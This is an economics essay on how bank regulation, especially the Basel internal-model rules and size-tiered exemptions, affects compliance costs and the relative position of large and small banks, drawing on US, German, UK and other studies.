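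Banks' financial accounts provide a check on bankers' own estimates. Siems describes a study by Cyree (2016) of bank holding companies with less than $5 billion in assets from 1991 to 2014. After the Dodd–Frank Act, the main US reform that followed the financial crisis, these companies' pre-tax returns and loans per employee fell, while their staff numbers and salary costs rose. Two earlier laws had little or modest effect. This supports the bankers' complaint that compliance takes staff away from lending. But all the banks in the study were small, and the law came soon after a deep recession, so the changes cannot be attributed to regulation alone.

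### How much of the cost comes from Basel

Basel probably accounts for well under half of the compliance costs that US community banks report. In the CSBS's 2025 survey, bankers attributed 27.2 percent of their compliance costs to safety and soundness rules, which include capital requirements (American Banker's *Community bankers say regulations no longer such big concern*). They attributed 24.9 percent to rules against money laundering, 22.5 percent to consumer protection and 10.2 percent to the Community Reinvestment Act, a US law on lending in poorer areas. Some of the remaining 15 percent, which includes applications and reporting, may also concern capital, but many of the safety and soundness rules are purely American.

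The surveys also leave out the cost of funding loans with more capital, which may be Basel's largest cost, because all five categories are administrative. They also provide no information about the international banks for which the Basel Committee designed its standards. Siems's largest quarter of banks started at $441 million in assets in 2015 and $922 million in 2024, and the St. Louis Fed excluded banks with more than $10 billion.

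European evidence is narrower, covering only what banks spend on reports to their supervisors, but it is closer to Basel because many of these reports cover capital and liquidity, on which Basel sets the standards. EU law requires the European Banking Authority (EBA) to measure this spending and recommend savings, at least for "small and non-complex" institutions (EBA's *Cost of compliance with supervisory reporting*). The EBA (2021) made 25 recommendations, which it expected to lower reporting costs by 15 to 24 percent and save small and non-complex institutions up to €188–288 million. If the same percentages apply to those institutions, they were spending about €1.2 billion on reporting. These forecasts do not show whether small banks pay proportionately more than large ones, but they suggest that part of the cost depends on how supervisors collect information, which supervisors can change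 without renegotiating a Basel standard.

### What payrolls show

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates compliance costs from employment data and job descriptions, without asking firms about those costs. The employment data come from a US government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014, which records how many people each workplace employs in each occupation and what it pays them. The job descriptions come from O*NET, a public database that lists about 22 tasks for each occupation.

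The researchers searched all 19,636 task descriptions for terms such as "regulation", "regulatory", "statute" and "compliance". They then read the matches and removed false ones, such as tasks in which "codes" meant computer programs, leaving 829.

In an earlier version of the paper, Trebbi and Zhang (2023) explain how they then weighted each task. A task scores 1 if its description mentions regulation directly and 0.75 if it contains only one of the other terms. They multiply this score by the share of the description that concerns regulation. For example, a task that involves keeping up with six subjects, including government regulation, counts as one-sixth. The average across an occupation's tasks, weighted by importance, gives the share of working time that the occupation spends on regulation. Compliance officers have the highest share, at 34.3 percent.

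The last step is to apply these shares to a firm's payroll. If *r* is an occupation's share and *w* is what the firm pays everyone in that occupation, the index is

100 × Σ(*r* × *w*) / Σ*w*

Suppose a firm has a wage bill of $10 million. It pays $200,000 to compliance officers and $1 million to people in an occupation that spends 5 percent of its time on regulation, and nobody else does regulatory work. The index counts 34.3 percent of the officers' pay ($68,600) and 5 percent of the other group's pay ($50,000) as compliance costs, which together make up about 1.2 percent of the wage bill.

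The index has moved as expected when rules changed. It rose for credit card issuers after a 2009 law restricted their fees. It fell for oil and gas producers after a 2005 law exempted them from some environmental rules, then rose again after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

The average firm spends 1.34 percent of its wage bill on regulatory tasks, or 3.33 percent under a broader definition that includes tax compliance. The share rises with firm size from about 1.1 percent in the smallest firms to a peak of about 1.67 percent near 500 employees, then falls. Trebbi and colleagues estimate that the average share for mid-sized firms is 47 percent higher than for the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than for the largest, though the gaps depend on how they group the firms. The pattern holds when they compare firms within the same detailed industry. It is clear in finance, retail and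 other services, and weaker in manufacturing and utilities.

Fixed costs can explain why the share falls above 500 employees. A large firm has enough regulatory work to keep specialists busy full time, and they probably do it more efficiently than managers who deal with it occasionally. Specialists do almost three times as large a share of regulatory work at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50.

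Fixed costs alone would make the share fall as firms grow, so they cannot explain why it rises up to 500 employees. Trebbi and colleagues consider whether size-tiered rules exempt small firms or inspectors leave them alone. To separate the two explanations, they examined twelve federal agencies over three-year periods. They measured stricter requirements by the change in the hours of paperwork each agency's rules required, and stricter enforcement by the change in its regulatory staff. They then estimated which tasks firms spent more on after each kind of change, and split the index accordingly. Tasks that respond to requirements account for 0.55 points of the 0.57-point gap between the smallest firms and those near 500 employees. Spending on tasks that respond to enforcement is about the same at every size.

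Exemptions are therefore the more likely explanation, but the test does not rule out uneven enforcement. A small firm that does not expect an inspection may skip the tasks a new rule requires, and in payroll data it would look the same as an exempt firm.

Firms that operate in several states have a higher index than single-state firms of the same size. This fits the argument that one common rule costs less to comply with than several different ones, although firms that expand into other states may differ in other ways.

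The index covers only the wages of a firm's own staff. It leaves out buildings, lost business and the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which may be the largest obstacle for a new firm. Adding an estimate for equipment raises the total by about 20 percent but does not remove the inverted U. The index also omits outside lawyers, accountants and consultants. Trebbi and colleagues consider this a small gap because outside advisers account for 2.8 percent of compliance costs in the securities industry and 8.7 percent in manufacturing in industry surveys. Community banks may rely on them more, since their own staff account for a little over 60 percent of the compliance spending they report.

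### Why the two kinds of data disagree

The bank surveys and the payroll data cover overlapping ranges of firm size, so differences in size can't easily explain why they disagree. If the banks in the St. Louis Fed's 2014 sample spent half their non-interest expenses on staff, at $60,000 per employee, the average bank would have about 16 employees in the smallest group and about 500 in the largest. Across that range, the share of spending that banks attribute to compliance falls by two-thirds, while the payroll index rises.

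The use of outside consultants does not explain the difference between the surveys and the index either. Even when the surveys are limited to staff costs, as the index is, compliance spending falls from 5.3 percent of non-interest expenses in the smallest group to 1.8 percent in the largest.

This is probably partly because the methods count different things. Bankers in the smallest quarter attribute 11.0 to 15.5 percent of personnel expenses to compliance, several times the index's average even on its broader definition. They can include any time a rule takes up. The index includes only tasks whose descriptions refer to regulation, and it assumes that people in the same occupation spend the same share of their time on those tasks in every firm. In a bank with 16 employees, a loan officer may also check disclosures and report suspicious payments because there is nobody else to do it, and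 the index would miss that work.

Trebbi and colleagues looked for this problem in more than 14 million job advertisements. For the same occupation, mid-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than either small or large ones, which suggests that the index, if anything, understates the inverted U. But the advertisements don't show how many hours employees spend using those skills, and they miss compliance work that chief executives do themselves.

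Exemptions are probably another part of the explanation. The banks surveyed all have to check for money laundering and keep up with changes in the law, whatever their size. The payroll data cover firms that face very different rules, and a shop with five employees is exempt from some requirements that apply to a chain with 500. The surveys therefore come closer to showing which firms pay more under the same rule, while the payroll data also reflect the effect of exemptions.

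This cannot be the full explanation, because the smallest firms outside banking also report the highest costs relative to their size. Mercatus Center's *Compliance Costs of Federal Workplace Regulations* describes a 2001 survey of 100 US manufacturers in which workplace rules cost firms with fewer than 100 employees 2.4 percent of their receipts, compared with 1.3 percent for firms with 100 to 499 employees and 1.5 percent for larger ones. The sample is too small for the difference between the last two figures to mean much. Either small firms overstate their costs, the payroll index understates them, or both.

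When a rule applies to every firm, the smallest firms probably bear the heaviest compliance burden relative to their size. Where lawmakers exempt small firms, the burden is heaviest for firms just too large for the exemption but too small to employ full-time specialists. Neither the surveys nor the payroll data show the largest firms bearing the heaviest burden, although the payroll index is higher for them than for the smallest firms. The Basel standards could produce either pattern, depending on which banks each country applies them to.

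### From higher costs to fewer firms

In the most recent survey used in the St. Louis Fed's 2018 study, 85 percent of bankers said that regulatory costs were important when they considered offers to buy their banks. These costs may not have been decisive, since a banker who is thinking of selling may have many other reasons, and a heavier burden on small firms does not prove that any of them closed.

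Two studies of the whole economy fit the fixed-cost model. Trebbi and colleagues report that Singla (2023), using a different measure of regulatory costs, finds that rising costs help make small firms smaller and large firms larger. They also cite Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019) when discussing the argument that regulation has reduced entry and increased concentration in the United States.

Showing that regulation caused these changes is harder. Governments may regulate an industry more heavily because a few firms already dominate it, or large firms may have lobbied for the rules. New technology can also both favour large firms and lead to new regulation. In the earlier version of their paper, Trebbi and Zhang found that a higher index went with a steeper long-term fall in the share of workplaces of a given size within an industry, but they state that this is not evidence that regulation caused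 the fall.

Across the US economy, the payroll index rose only from 1.49 percent of wages in 2002 to 1.59 percent in 2014, which suggests that rising in-house compliance work did not reshape most markets in those years. Compliance could still have mattered in industries whose rules changed a great deal, or through costs that the index omits.

Studies of particular rules find larger effects, especially on new and small firms. Trebbi and colleagues cite List and others (2003), who found that air quality regulation greatly reduced the number of new plants in New York State between 1980 and 1990, and Thomas (1990), who found that US drug regulation had large negative effects on small pharmaceutical companies. These studies are better evidence of cause because each follows one set of rules, but their results may not apply to other industries.

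Bank surveys and payroll records leave out firms that never opened. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) comes closer to measuring the effect on newcomers by studying companies that could sell shares to the public but may choose not to. From the way firms avoid crossing size limits, it estimates that disclosure and governance rules cost the median US public company 4.1 percent of its market value. These costs discourage private companies from going public more than they push public companies to leave the stock market. This fits the prediction that a costly rule reduces entry before it increases exit, and it suggests that a newcomer may be worse placed than an established firm of the same size. However, the paper finds that higher regulatory costs explain only a small fraction of the decline in the number of US public companies.

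## What happened to large and small banks when Basel II let banks use their own models

Basel II is the most direct test of whether a complex international standard favours large firms. Any bank could apply to use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, but building the models and getting supervisors to approve them cost so much that mainly the largest banks applied. Researchers could compare banks that used IRB with banks that didn't within the same country, and sometimes on loans to the same borrower.

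The reward for adopting the approach was a lower capital requirement. At the 8 percent minimum, a bank needs €8 of capital for a €100 loan with a risk weight of 100 percent. If its model cuts the risk weight to 50 percent, it needs only €4 and can borrow the other €4. If shareholders expect a return 6 percentage points above what depositors get, the bank saves €0.24 a year, or about a quarter of a percentage point on the loan's interest rate. At that rate, a rating system that costs €5 million a year pays for itself only if the bank has more than about €2.1 billion of such loans.

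### A forecast for small US banks

Some economists expected small banks to lose very little. In a study for the Federal Reserve, *Potential Competitive Effects of Basel II on Banks in SME Credit Markets*, Berger (2004) examined US lending to small and medium-sized businesses. US regulators planned to require about ten very large organisations to adopt the advanced IRB approach, in which a bank estimates the size of losses as well as the probability of default. Others could opt in or stay on Basel I risk weights.

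Berger predicted only a minor effect on most community banks, those with less than $1 billion in assets, because they serve different borrowers from the large banks. Cheaper capital for large banks does little harm to a community bank whose customers they would turn down anyway. A large bank typically lends on the basis of figures it can process in bulk, such as a firm's accounts or the owner's credit history. A community bank often lends to firms that lack good figures, so it relies on what its loan officer has learned over the years about the owner, the suppliers and the neighbourhood. Such knowledge is hard to communicate through many layers of management. In the research Berger reviewed, large banks lent to older and financially stronger firms, at longer distances and lower interest rates. After large banks merged and cut back their small-business lending, other local banks seemed to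 replace most of it.

Berger was less confident about large banks that did not adopt the models. They made the same kinds of loans as the adopters, so they might lose business over even a small cost difference. He also warned that a minority of small banks might lend in the same way as large ones.

The United States is not a clean test of this forecast. Regulators did not let any large bank use its own models to set its capital requirements until 2014, and by then Congress had barred those requirements from falling below the standardised ones. Germany and Britain let banks choose between models and the standardised approach much earlier.

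### How German banks reported risk

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's credit register, which records each bank's loans to a firm if they total at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 applied to use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Those 45 made about half the loans and had average assets of €133 billion, compared with €1.3 billion for the others.

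The 45 banks could not switch all their lending to their own models at once when the rules took effect in 2007. Each divided its loans into portfolios, such as loans to firms in one industry, and supervisors approved the models portfolio by portfolio. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and it had up to five years to complete the switch. It could not move individual loans into or out of a portfolio. For several years, therefore, a bank's capital requirements depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others, and it reported a probability of default for both.

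Suppose a machine maker borrows from two of these banks. The first bank's loan is in an approved portfolio, so a lower estimate of the firm's probability of default reduces the bank's capital requirement. The second bank's loan is in a portfolio awaiting approval, where the risk weight is 100 percent before collateral, whatever the estimate. Both banks are estimating the chance that the same firm will default within a year, so their estimates should be close. If the first bank's estimates are consistently lower, the firm's riskiness can't explain the difference.

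Banks reported probabilities of default 22 to 29 percent lower for the same firm in the same year when the loan was in an approved portfolio. Behn and colleagues state that this made capital requirements 12.5 to 17.5 percent lower, but strictly, those percentages are how much capital requirements would have to rise to correct the error. At the median reported probability of 0.38 percent, a bank needs capital equal to 5.19 percent of an unsecured loan, and correcting the probability would raise this to between 5.85 and 6.09 percent.

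The banks' estimates can also be checked against what borrowers went on to do. These are averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012:

| | Loans awaiting model approval | Loans under approved models |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Initial loss rate | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

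Where the estimates did not affect capital, banks slightly overstated defaults. Where they did, banks understated defaults by about a third.

Behn and colleagues then calculated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital if the formula had used actual default rates, an increase of 76 percent for the unsecured part of the modelled loans. The loans that banks rated safest accounted for €24.4 billion of this. Banks gave these loans an average default probability of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of them defaulted. Using the actual rate would raise the capital needed from 1.9 to 6.1 percent of the loan. The total is a rough estimate from years that included a deep recession, when defaults are unusually high, but the reported probabilities were also too low in the years of recovery.

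It is less clear whether the banks knew that their estimates were too low, and Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain, reported lower probabilities for the same firm. Banks also charged higher interest on the modelled loans, which suggests that they recognised the risk. However, the researchers had to infer interest rates from firms' accounts and could do so for only a small part of the sample. An innocent explanation is that a bank wins the most business from firms that its model happens to rate too favourably, so these firms are overrepresented among its loans. This would fit the finding that the error was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before.

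Evidence from other countries is similar. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 mostly rich countries from 2004 to 2010. After a bank received approval for the IRB approach, the ratio of its risk-weighted assets to its total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points. This raised the average bank's reported capital ratio by 0.64 points without any new capital. The fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks and in countries where supervisors had many IRB banks to oversee. A similar problem could arise with AI developers' safety frameworks if regulators rely on developers to measure the risks of their own models.

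### Which German banks gained business

The German banks that adopted the IRB approach expanded their lending. Behn and colleagues compared each bank's average lending to companies in the two years before the reform with its average in the two years after. Lending by the IRB banks rose by about 9 percent relative to lending by the other banks.

This figure could result from IRB banks' lending growing by 9 percent while other banks' lending stayed the same, or from other banks' lending falling by about 8 percent while IRB banks' lending stayed the same, so it does not show that small banks shrank. In the German data, total lending by the other banks was roughly flat or slightly down, while lending by the IRB banks rose sharply. If the IRB banks began with half the market and grew by 9 percent while the others did not grow, their share would rise to about 52 percent. In a market with an HHI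 of 500, nearly all of it due to those banks, the index would rise by about 44 points, which is a modest shift towards large banks.

Large banks might have grown faster in those years for other reasons, such as strong demand from the big companies they serve. Two further comparisons make this less likely to be the whole explanation. When a firm borrowed from both kinds of bank, the IRB banks increased their lending to it by more, especially if the firm had a low reported probability of default, so that the bank needed little capital for the loan under the models. Within the IRB banks, loans in approved portfolios grew about 8 percent more than loans in portfolios still awaiting approval.

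Both sets of loans in the within-bank comparison belonged to banks that had already paid for compliance departments and computer systems, so spreading the cost of paperwork over more loans can't explain why one set grew faster. The modelled loans had a lower substantive cost because each needed about 1 percentage point less capital. Administrative cost mattered earlier, when it determined which banks could afford the models. Hakenes and Schnabel's model also combines a fixed cost with a lower capital requirement.

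Regulators had intended only a small part of this advantage, and more of it came from the way banks estimated risk. When Behn and colleagues applied the IRB formula to the loans still awaiting approval, using the banks' own estimates, the average risk weight fell only from 61.6 to 59.0 percent. Modelled loans had an average weight of 49.0 percent. Some of the remaining gap could reflect differences between borrowers, but for the same firm in the same year it was still about 6.5 percentage points. Among the IRB banks, the larger ones understated default probabilities less, so the advantage did not simply increase with size.

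The gain in lending may not have lasted. The period studied after the reform was short and extended into the financial crisis, and the IRB banks cut their lending more than the others after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The results do not contradict Berger's forecast, because the German register leaves out small loans, where he expected knowledge of local borrowers to protect small banks.

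### The UK mortgage market

Under Basel I, every British lender had the same risk weight for mortgages, 50 percent. When Basel II took effect in 2008, the standardised weight fell to 35 percent on the part of a mortgage up to 80 percent of the property's value, and rose to 75 percent on any part above that. Lenders that used their own models, including all of the six largest, generally had lower weights. *Specialisation in mortgage risk under Basel II* (Benetton, Eckley and colleagues, 2017) reports that the gap between modelled and standardised weights in 2015 was about 30 percentage points on mortgages below half the property's value and less than 15 points on those above 80 percent.

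The models therefore gave the safest mortgages an average risk weight of about 5 percent. At the 8 percent minimum, a lender with a model would need £400 of capital for a £100,000 mortgage, while a lender without one would need £2,800.

Benetton and colleagues used data on about 7 million mortgages issued between 2005 and 2015. They measured how much more interest rates fell after the reform at lenders using their own models than at other lenders. This difference alone could be misleading, because the financial crisis affected large and small lenders differently. So they calculated it separately for mortgages up to 75 percent of the property's value and for those above 75 percent, then subtracted one result from the other. This removes the effect of anything that changed all of a lender's mortgage rates by the same amount, such as a rise in its own borrowing costs.

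Lenders with their own models cut rates on lower-risk mortgages by 0.32 percentage points more than other lenders did, and the share of such mortgages in their lending rose by about 12 percentage points more. Better borrowers do not seem to explain the lower rates, because these lenders' lower-risk mortgages were, if anything, more likely to fall into arrears. A difference of 0.3 points saves a typical borrower with a £100,000 mortgage about £170 a year and is enough to move a lender several places in price comparison tables.

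Small lenders did not have to leave the market, but they specialised more in loans that were large relative to the value of the property, where their disadvantage was smaller. Those loans are riskier, and the lenders making them tended to have less sophisticated risk management. The reform may have raised the risk of failure for small lenders and lowered it for the largest ones.

The size of the effect depended on how much spare capital lenders had. Benetton and colleagues found that risk weights had no measurable effect on prices at lenders whose capital was more than about 6 percentage points above their requirement. The version published later, *Capital requirements and mortgage pricing* (Garbarino, Kirwin and colleagues, 2021), estimates that cutting the capital requirement by 1 percentage point lowers mortgage rates by 0.10 to 0.16 points on average. At the 8 percent minimum, a 30-point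 gap in risk weights equals 2.4 points of capital, which would mean a difference of 0.24 to 0.38 points in the mortgage rate.

Swiss evidence suggests a smaller effect. *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing* (2020) examines an extra capital requirement on Swiss mortgages. Banks that specialised in mortgages or had little spare capital raised their rates by 0.08 percentage points more than other banks did, and total mortgage growth did not slow significantly. But the requirement did not give large banks a separate way to calculate their capital requirements, so the study does not test the advantage that Basel II created.

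To estimate the effect on concentration, Benetton (2021), in *Leverage Regulation and Market Structure*, built a model of how UK borrowers choose mortgages and how lenders set their rates. It implies that large lenders' regulatory cost advantage increased concentration by about 20 percent. Benetton's 2018 draft gives more detail on two simulations for first-time buyers, in which every lender uses standardised weights or every lender has a model:

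| | Actual rules | All on standardised weights | All on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 1,597 | 1,072 | 1,310 |
| Share of the six largest lenders | 85% | 59% | 74% |
| Average interest rate | 2.72% | 3.22% | 2.58% |
| Change in number of borrowers | – | −14% | +1% |

Both changes reduce concentration, but they have opposite effects on borrowers. Putting everyone on standardised weights removes the large lenders' advantage by raising their costs. Borrowers pay half a percentage point more, but the capital left after expected losses roughly doubles. Giving everyone a model lowers borrowing costs but leaves small lenders with less capital. That simulation assumes the regulator pays for the models. If small lenders had to pay, they would again face the fixed cost that kept them from using models.

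The draft's figures imply reductions in concentration of 18 to 33 percent, so the published estimate of 20 percent is near the low end. Either way, most of the concentration remains when all lenders face the same rules. In Benetton's model, the biggest lenders also attract customers through well-known brands and large branch networks, and changing the capital rules does not remove those advantages.

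### How Basel III limits the models

The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms restricted banks' use of internal models. Banks may no longer use the advanced version (A-IRB) for loans to large companies or other banks, because defaults on these loans are too rare to estimate losses well, and they may not use any credit-risk model for shares. *A-IRB to lose credit risk reach under Basel III* reports that banks in the Americas expected the modelled share of their risk-weighted assets to fall from 67 to 40 percent under the full rules.

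The reforms also set minimum values for banks' estimates. For loans to companies, the estimated probability of default cannot be below 0.05 percent. This minimum would have done little to correct the underestimates in Germany, because banks there already gave their safest group of loans an average probability of 0.06 percent, and the actual default rate was about nine times as high.

The 72.5 percent output floor is a broader limit, but it would not have affected a bank with the average German weights, because 49.0 is about 80 percent of 61.6. The floor affects banks whose models produce very low weights across most of their business. A bank with a mix of loans can still keep a very low weight on its safest ones, as long as its total stays above the floor.

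The change could be larger for British mortgages, partly because Basel III also makes the standardised approach more sensitive to risk. The Committee cut the standardised weight for a mortgage of up to half the property's value from 35 percent to 20. If a large lender's model still gives 5 percent, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. If the lender held only such mortgages, the output floor would raise its modelled weight to 14.5 percent and reduce the gap to 5.5 points. Small lenders would gain more from the lower standardised weights than from tighter limits on large lenders' models, and they would not have to build a model to benefit.

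Supervisors have also checked the models more closely. Behn and colleagues describe a European Central Bank review that began in 2017 and involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. It is too early to say how much these measures have reduced large banks' advantage, because countries are still introducing the rules and US regulators published their latest proposal only in March 2026.

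### Other reasons for having fewer banks

The German and UK studies cover prices and market shares among existing banks, and do not show that Basel II caused any bank to close. The choice between models and standardised weights also cannot explain the long decline in the number of US banks, which began before Basel I. Large US banks were still waiting for approval to use their models when the number of new banks collapsed after the financial crisis.

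*Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2016) reports that the number of new US banks fell from more than 130 a year to less than one. Many people blamed the regulation that followed the crisis, but the economy was also weak and interest rates were very low. Low rates hurt new banks in particular because much of their income comes from the difference between loan and deposit rates, which narrows when loan rates fall and deposit rates are already close to zero.

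Adams and Gramlich used data from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how the decision to open a bank depended on economic conditions. They found that at least 75 percent of the decline in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation. If about 130 fewer banks opened each year, economic conditions alone would account for about 98 of them.

Regulation by itself could have accounted for more than the remaining quarter. Some of the people deterred by low profits might have stayed out because of the new rules even in a strong economy, but the estimate includes all of them in the 75 percent. Adams and Gramlich acknowledge that the separate effect of regulation is harder to measure.

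Others give regulation more weight. *What dearth of new banks means for the industry's future*, an opinion piece in American Banker, cites Richmond Fed research as evidence that regulatory policy played a significant part. A banker interviewed by the Richmond Fed said many people in the business thought it was "just not worth it to start a bank today", and that younger colleagues were frustrated with both regulation and the economy. Such complaints help explain why founders hesitate, but they cannot separate the effect of regulation from that of the economy. A stronger test would be whether new banks returned once interest rates rose while the rules stayed the same.

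## What happens when smaller firms are exempted

Governments can protect small banks from the fixed costs of a complex standard by requiring less of them. Size-tiered rules are common in banking, where the Basel Committee leaves the treatment of purely domestic banks to each country. Researchers can also use these tiers to estimate a rule's cost from how much growth firms give up to stay below the size limit.

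### What countries drop for small banks

Beissinger, Coelho and Zamil (2026), in *Simple, resilient and proportional*, compare the rules for small banks in six jurisdictions. The capital rules differ most:

| Jurisdiction | Capital rules for eligible small banks |
|---|---|
| United States, Switzerland | A ratio of capital to total assets, higher than Basel's, replaces risk-weighted requirements |
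| United Kingdom | Risk weights stay, but one capital buffer can replace several and market risk is simpler to calculate |
| China | No buffers and no market-risk requirement, but a higher minimum for the highest-quality capital |
| Brazil | Risk-weighted requirements with limited simplifications |
| European Union | Broadly the same requirements as for other banks, with simpler reports and disclosures |

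Two of the six exempt small banks from numerical liquidity requirements altogether. Most leave the limits on lending to a single borrower almost unchanged.

The argument for tiered rules is that some rules cost a small bank a lot and make it little safer. A lender that takes local deposits and makes local mortgages has few of the risks that Basel's market-risk formulas measure, but it still has to pay someone to understand them. Regulators often ask for something in return for simpler rules. Switzerland limits its simpler regime to small banks that are "particularly liquid and well capitalised", according to *Cat. 4 and 5 / Small banks regime*, a page from the Swiss supervisor FINMA. SUERF's *Proportionality in banking regulation* notes that several countries outside the Basel Committee also tighten one rule when they simplify another.

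### One ratio instead of risk weights

Since 2020, a US bank with less than $10 billion in assets has been able to replace its risk-weighted calculations with the community bank leverage ratio. It divides its tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, by its average total assets, and the result must exceed a set percentage. The bank must also do little trading and have limited off-balance-sheet commitments, such as loans it has promised but not yet paid out.

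Regulators originally set the percentage at 9. In November 2025 they proposed lowering it to 8, the minimum Congress allows, and in April 2026 they adopted the proposal unchanged, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio* (2026). Under the new rule, which took effect in July 2026, a bank that stops qualifying has four quarters to recover instead of two, provided its ratio stays above 7 percent.

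The single leverage ratio is simpler than the risk-weighted rules but usually requires more capital. Under the risk-weighted rules, a bank with $500 million in assets and an average risk weight of 70 percent needs tier 1 capital of 8 percent of $350 million, or $28 million, to count as well capitalised. The leverage ratio requires $45 million at 9 percent and $40 million at 8 percent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies that issued the rule, reports in *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) that 1,768 community banking groups qualified but had not joined, and that only five of them would face a lower tier 1 requirement under the new ratio.

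The higher requirement costs a bank nothing if it already holds the capital, as many do. The median participant has a ratio of 11.9 percent, which would be about $60 million of capital in the example. Banks with more capital are therefore more likely to join. In mid-2025, 31 percent of otherwise eligible banks with ratios between 9 and 10 percent had joined, compared with 57 percent of those above 12 percent. Smaller banks also join more often, as one would expect if the saving is a fixed sum. Among qualifying groups, 57 percent of those with less than $500 million in assets had joined, compared with 28 percent of those with more than $1 billion.

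Only 48 percent of qualifying groups had joined. The rest kept calculating risk weights, though they could have stopped, which suggests that for many small banks this part of Basel costs little to maintain. They had already paid for the systems, however, so their choice is weaker evidence of what those systems would cost a new bank. Some participants kept their old systems running in case they stopped qualifying, and so lost part of the saving. The agencies expect the lower ratio and longer recovery period to reduce this problem, and estimate that about 320 more banks will join.

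Removing risk weights also changes what banks want to hold. A government bond and an unsecured loan now require the same capital, so a bank can switch to the riskier asset without needing more capital. In the year after joining, banks' loans as a share of assets rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Some of these banks may have joined because they already planned to lend more. The OCC cites two working papers, Liu (2025) and Lu (2024), as evidence that participants moved towards higher-yielding assets and had modest increases in bad loans or other signs of risk. However, it considers the overall effect on risk-taking muted.

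### The British alternative

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the bank supervisor within the Bank of England, kept risk weights for small banks and simplified the rules around them. The PRA's *PS15/23* (2023) sets out who can use the simpler regime. Banks and building societies qualify if their assets average no more than £20 billion over three years, at least 85 percent of their lending and other credit exposures are in the UK, and they do not use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The PRA's *PS4/26* (2026) completed the capital rules, which apply from January 2027.

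The savings on paperwork are modest. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS20/25* (2025) estimates that simpler reporting will save each firm £10,000 to £20,000 a year. Reviewing capital and liquidity plans every two years instead of annually will save an established firm another £71,000 to £285,000 over two years. Together, these savings come to roughly £45,000 to £160,000 a year.

For a bank near the £20 billion limit, the difference in capital probably matters more than the extra paperwork. In the PRA's modelling of the draft rules, capital requirements and buffers were lower inside the regime than outside it by about 0.4 percent of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with £8 billion in risk-weighted assets, that is £32 million. If this capital costs 6 percentage points more than the debt it replaces, leaving the regime costs about £1.9 million a year, more than ten times the cost of the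 paperwork.

By October 2025, 56 of about 80 eligible British firms had joined the regime for smaller firms, a larger proportion than in the United States. One likely reason is that the British regime does not generally require more capital than the full rules. The PRA also argues that using the same risk weights for small and larger banks avoids another barrier to growth. A British bank that outgrows the regime already calculates risk weights, while a US bank that has relied on the leverage ratio may have to build or buy a system to do so.

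### Banks that stay just below the line

In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) infer the cost of regulation from banks that avoid crossing a size threshold. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 set thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. Banks above $10 billion had to run annual stress tests, accept a cap on debit card fees and report to a new consumer protection agency. Those above $50 billion also faced additional capital and liquidity requirements and had to prepare plans for their own failure. Many of these rules exist only in US law, so the results are better evidence of the effects of size thresholds than of the cost of Basel standards.

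For every bank with $9–10 billion in assets, there were 1.09 banks with $10–11 billion before the act and 0.42 afterwards. Nothing similar happened at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules started, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain the change. The clustering below $10 billion weakened after Congress relaxed many of the requirements in 2018.

To see how this reveals a cost, suppose a bank would be most profitable with $11 billion in assets. In Alvero and colleagues' model, a bank has to offer depositors higher rates to attract more money, so a smaller bank earns more on each dollar. If *S* is its most profitable size and it earns 1.6 percent on its assets at that size, its profit with assets of *A* is

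0.016 × *A* × (1 + ln(*S*/*A*))

The bank earns $176 million a year with $11 billion and $175.25 million with $10 billion, so staying at the limit costs it $0.75 million a year. If crossing the limit adds a fixed cost of $1 million a year, the bank stays at $10 billion, but if the added cost is $0.5 million, it grows. A bank whose best size is $12 billion would lose $2.8 million by stopping at the limit, so it crosses in either case. When the added cost is $1 million, banks with a best size of up to about $11.2 billion stay at the limit.

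The researchers used the number of banks missing above each limit to estimate the best size of the largest bank that still finds it worthwhile to stay below the limit. If that size is *m* times the limit, the cost of crossing, as a share of profit, is 1 − (1 + ln *m*)/*m*. At the $10 billion limit, *m* is about 1.1 and the cost is 0.41 percent of annual profit. Crossing the $50 billion limit adds 0.11 percent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two together cost $4.16 million a year, enough to employ 52 compliance officers.

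Two surveys that Alvero and colleagues cite put the cost of the act at 1.8 and 9.9 percent of banks' profits. Alvero and colleagues suspect that bankers exaggerate to win relief. But the surveys are not exactly comparable with the estimate from bank sizes, which covers only the rules that start at the size limits, while bankers may also count parts of the act that apply to every bank. The estimate from bank sizes could also be too high if some banks stayed below the limits because they expected Congress to raise them.

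### How large the growth penalty is

A small cost can keep a bank well below its most profitable size, because profit changes very little near that size. In the data, a cost of 0.41 percent of profit led some banks to give up about 9 percent of their assets. A shortage of banks above a size limit is therefore good evidence that banks respond to the limit, but not that the rule is expensive.

For most growing banks, the limit only delays expansion. Assets in the sample grew by an average of 7.7 percent a year. At that rate, a bank's best size takes about a year and a half to rise from $10 billion to $11.2 billion, the point at which crossing the limit becomes worthwhile in the example.

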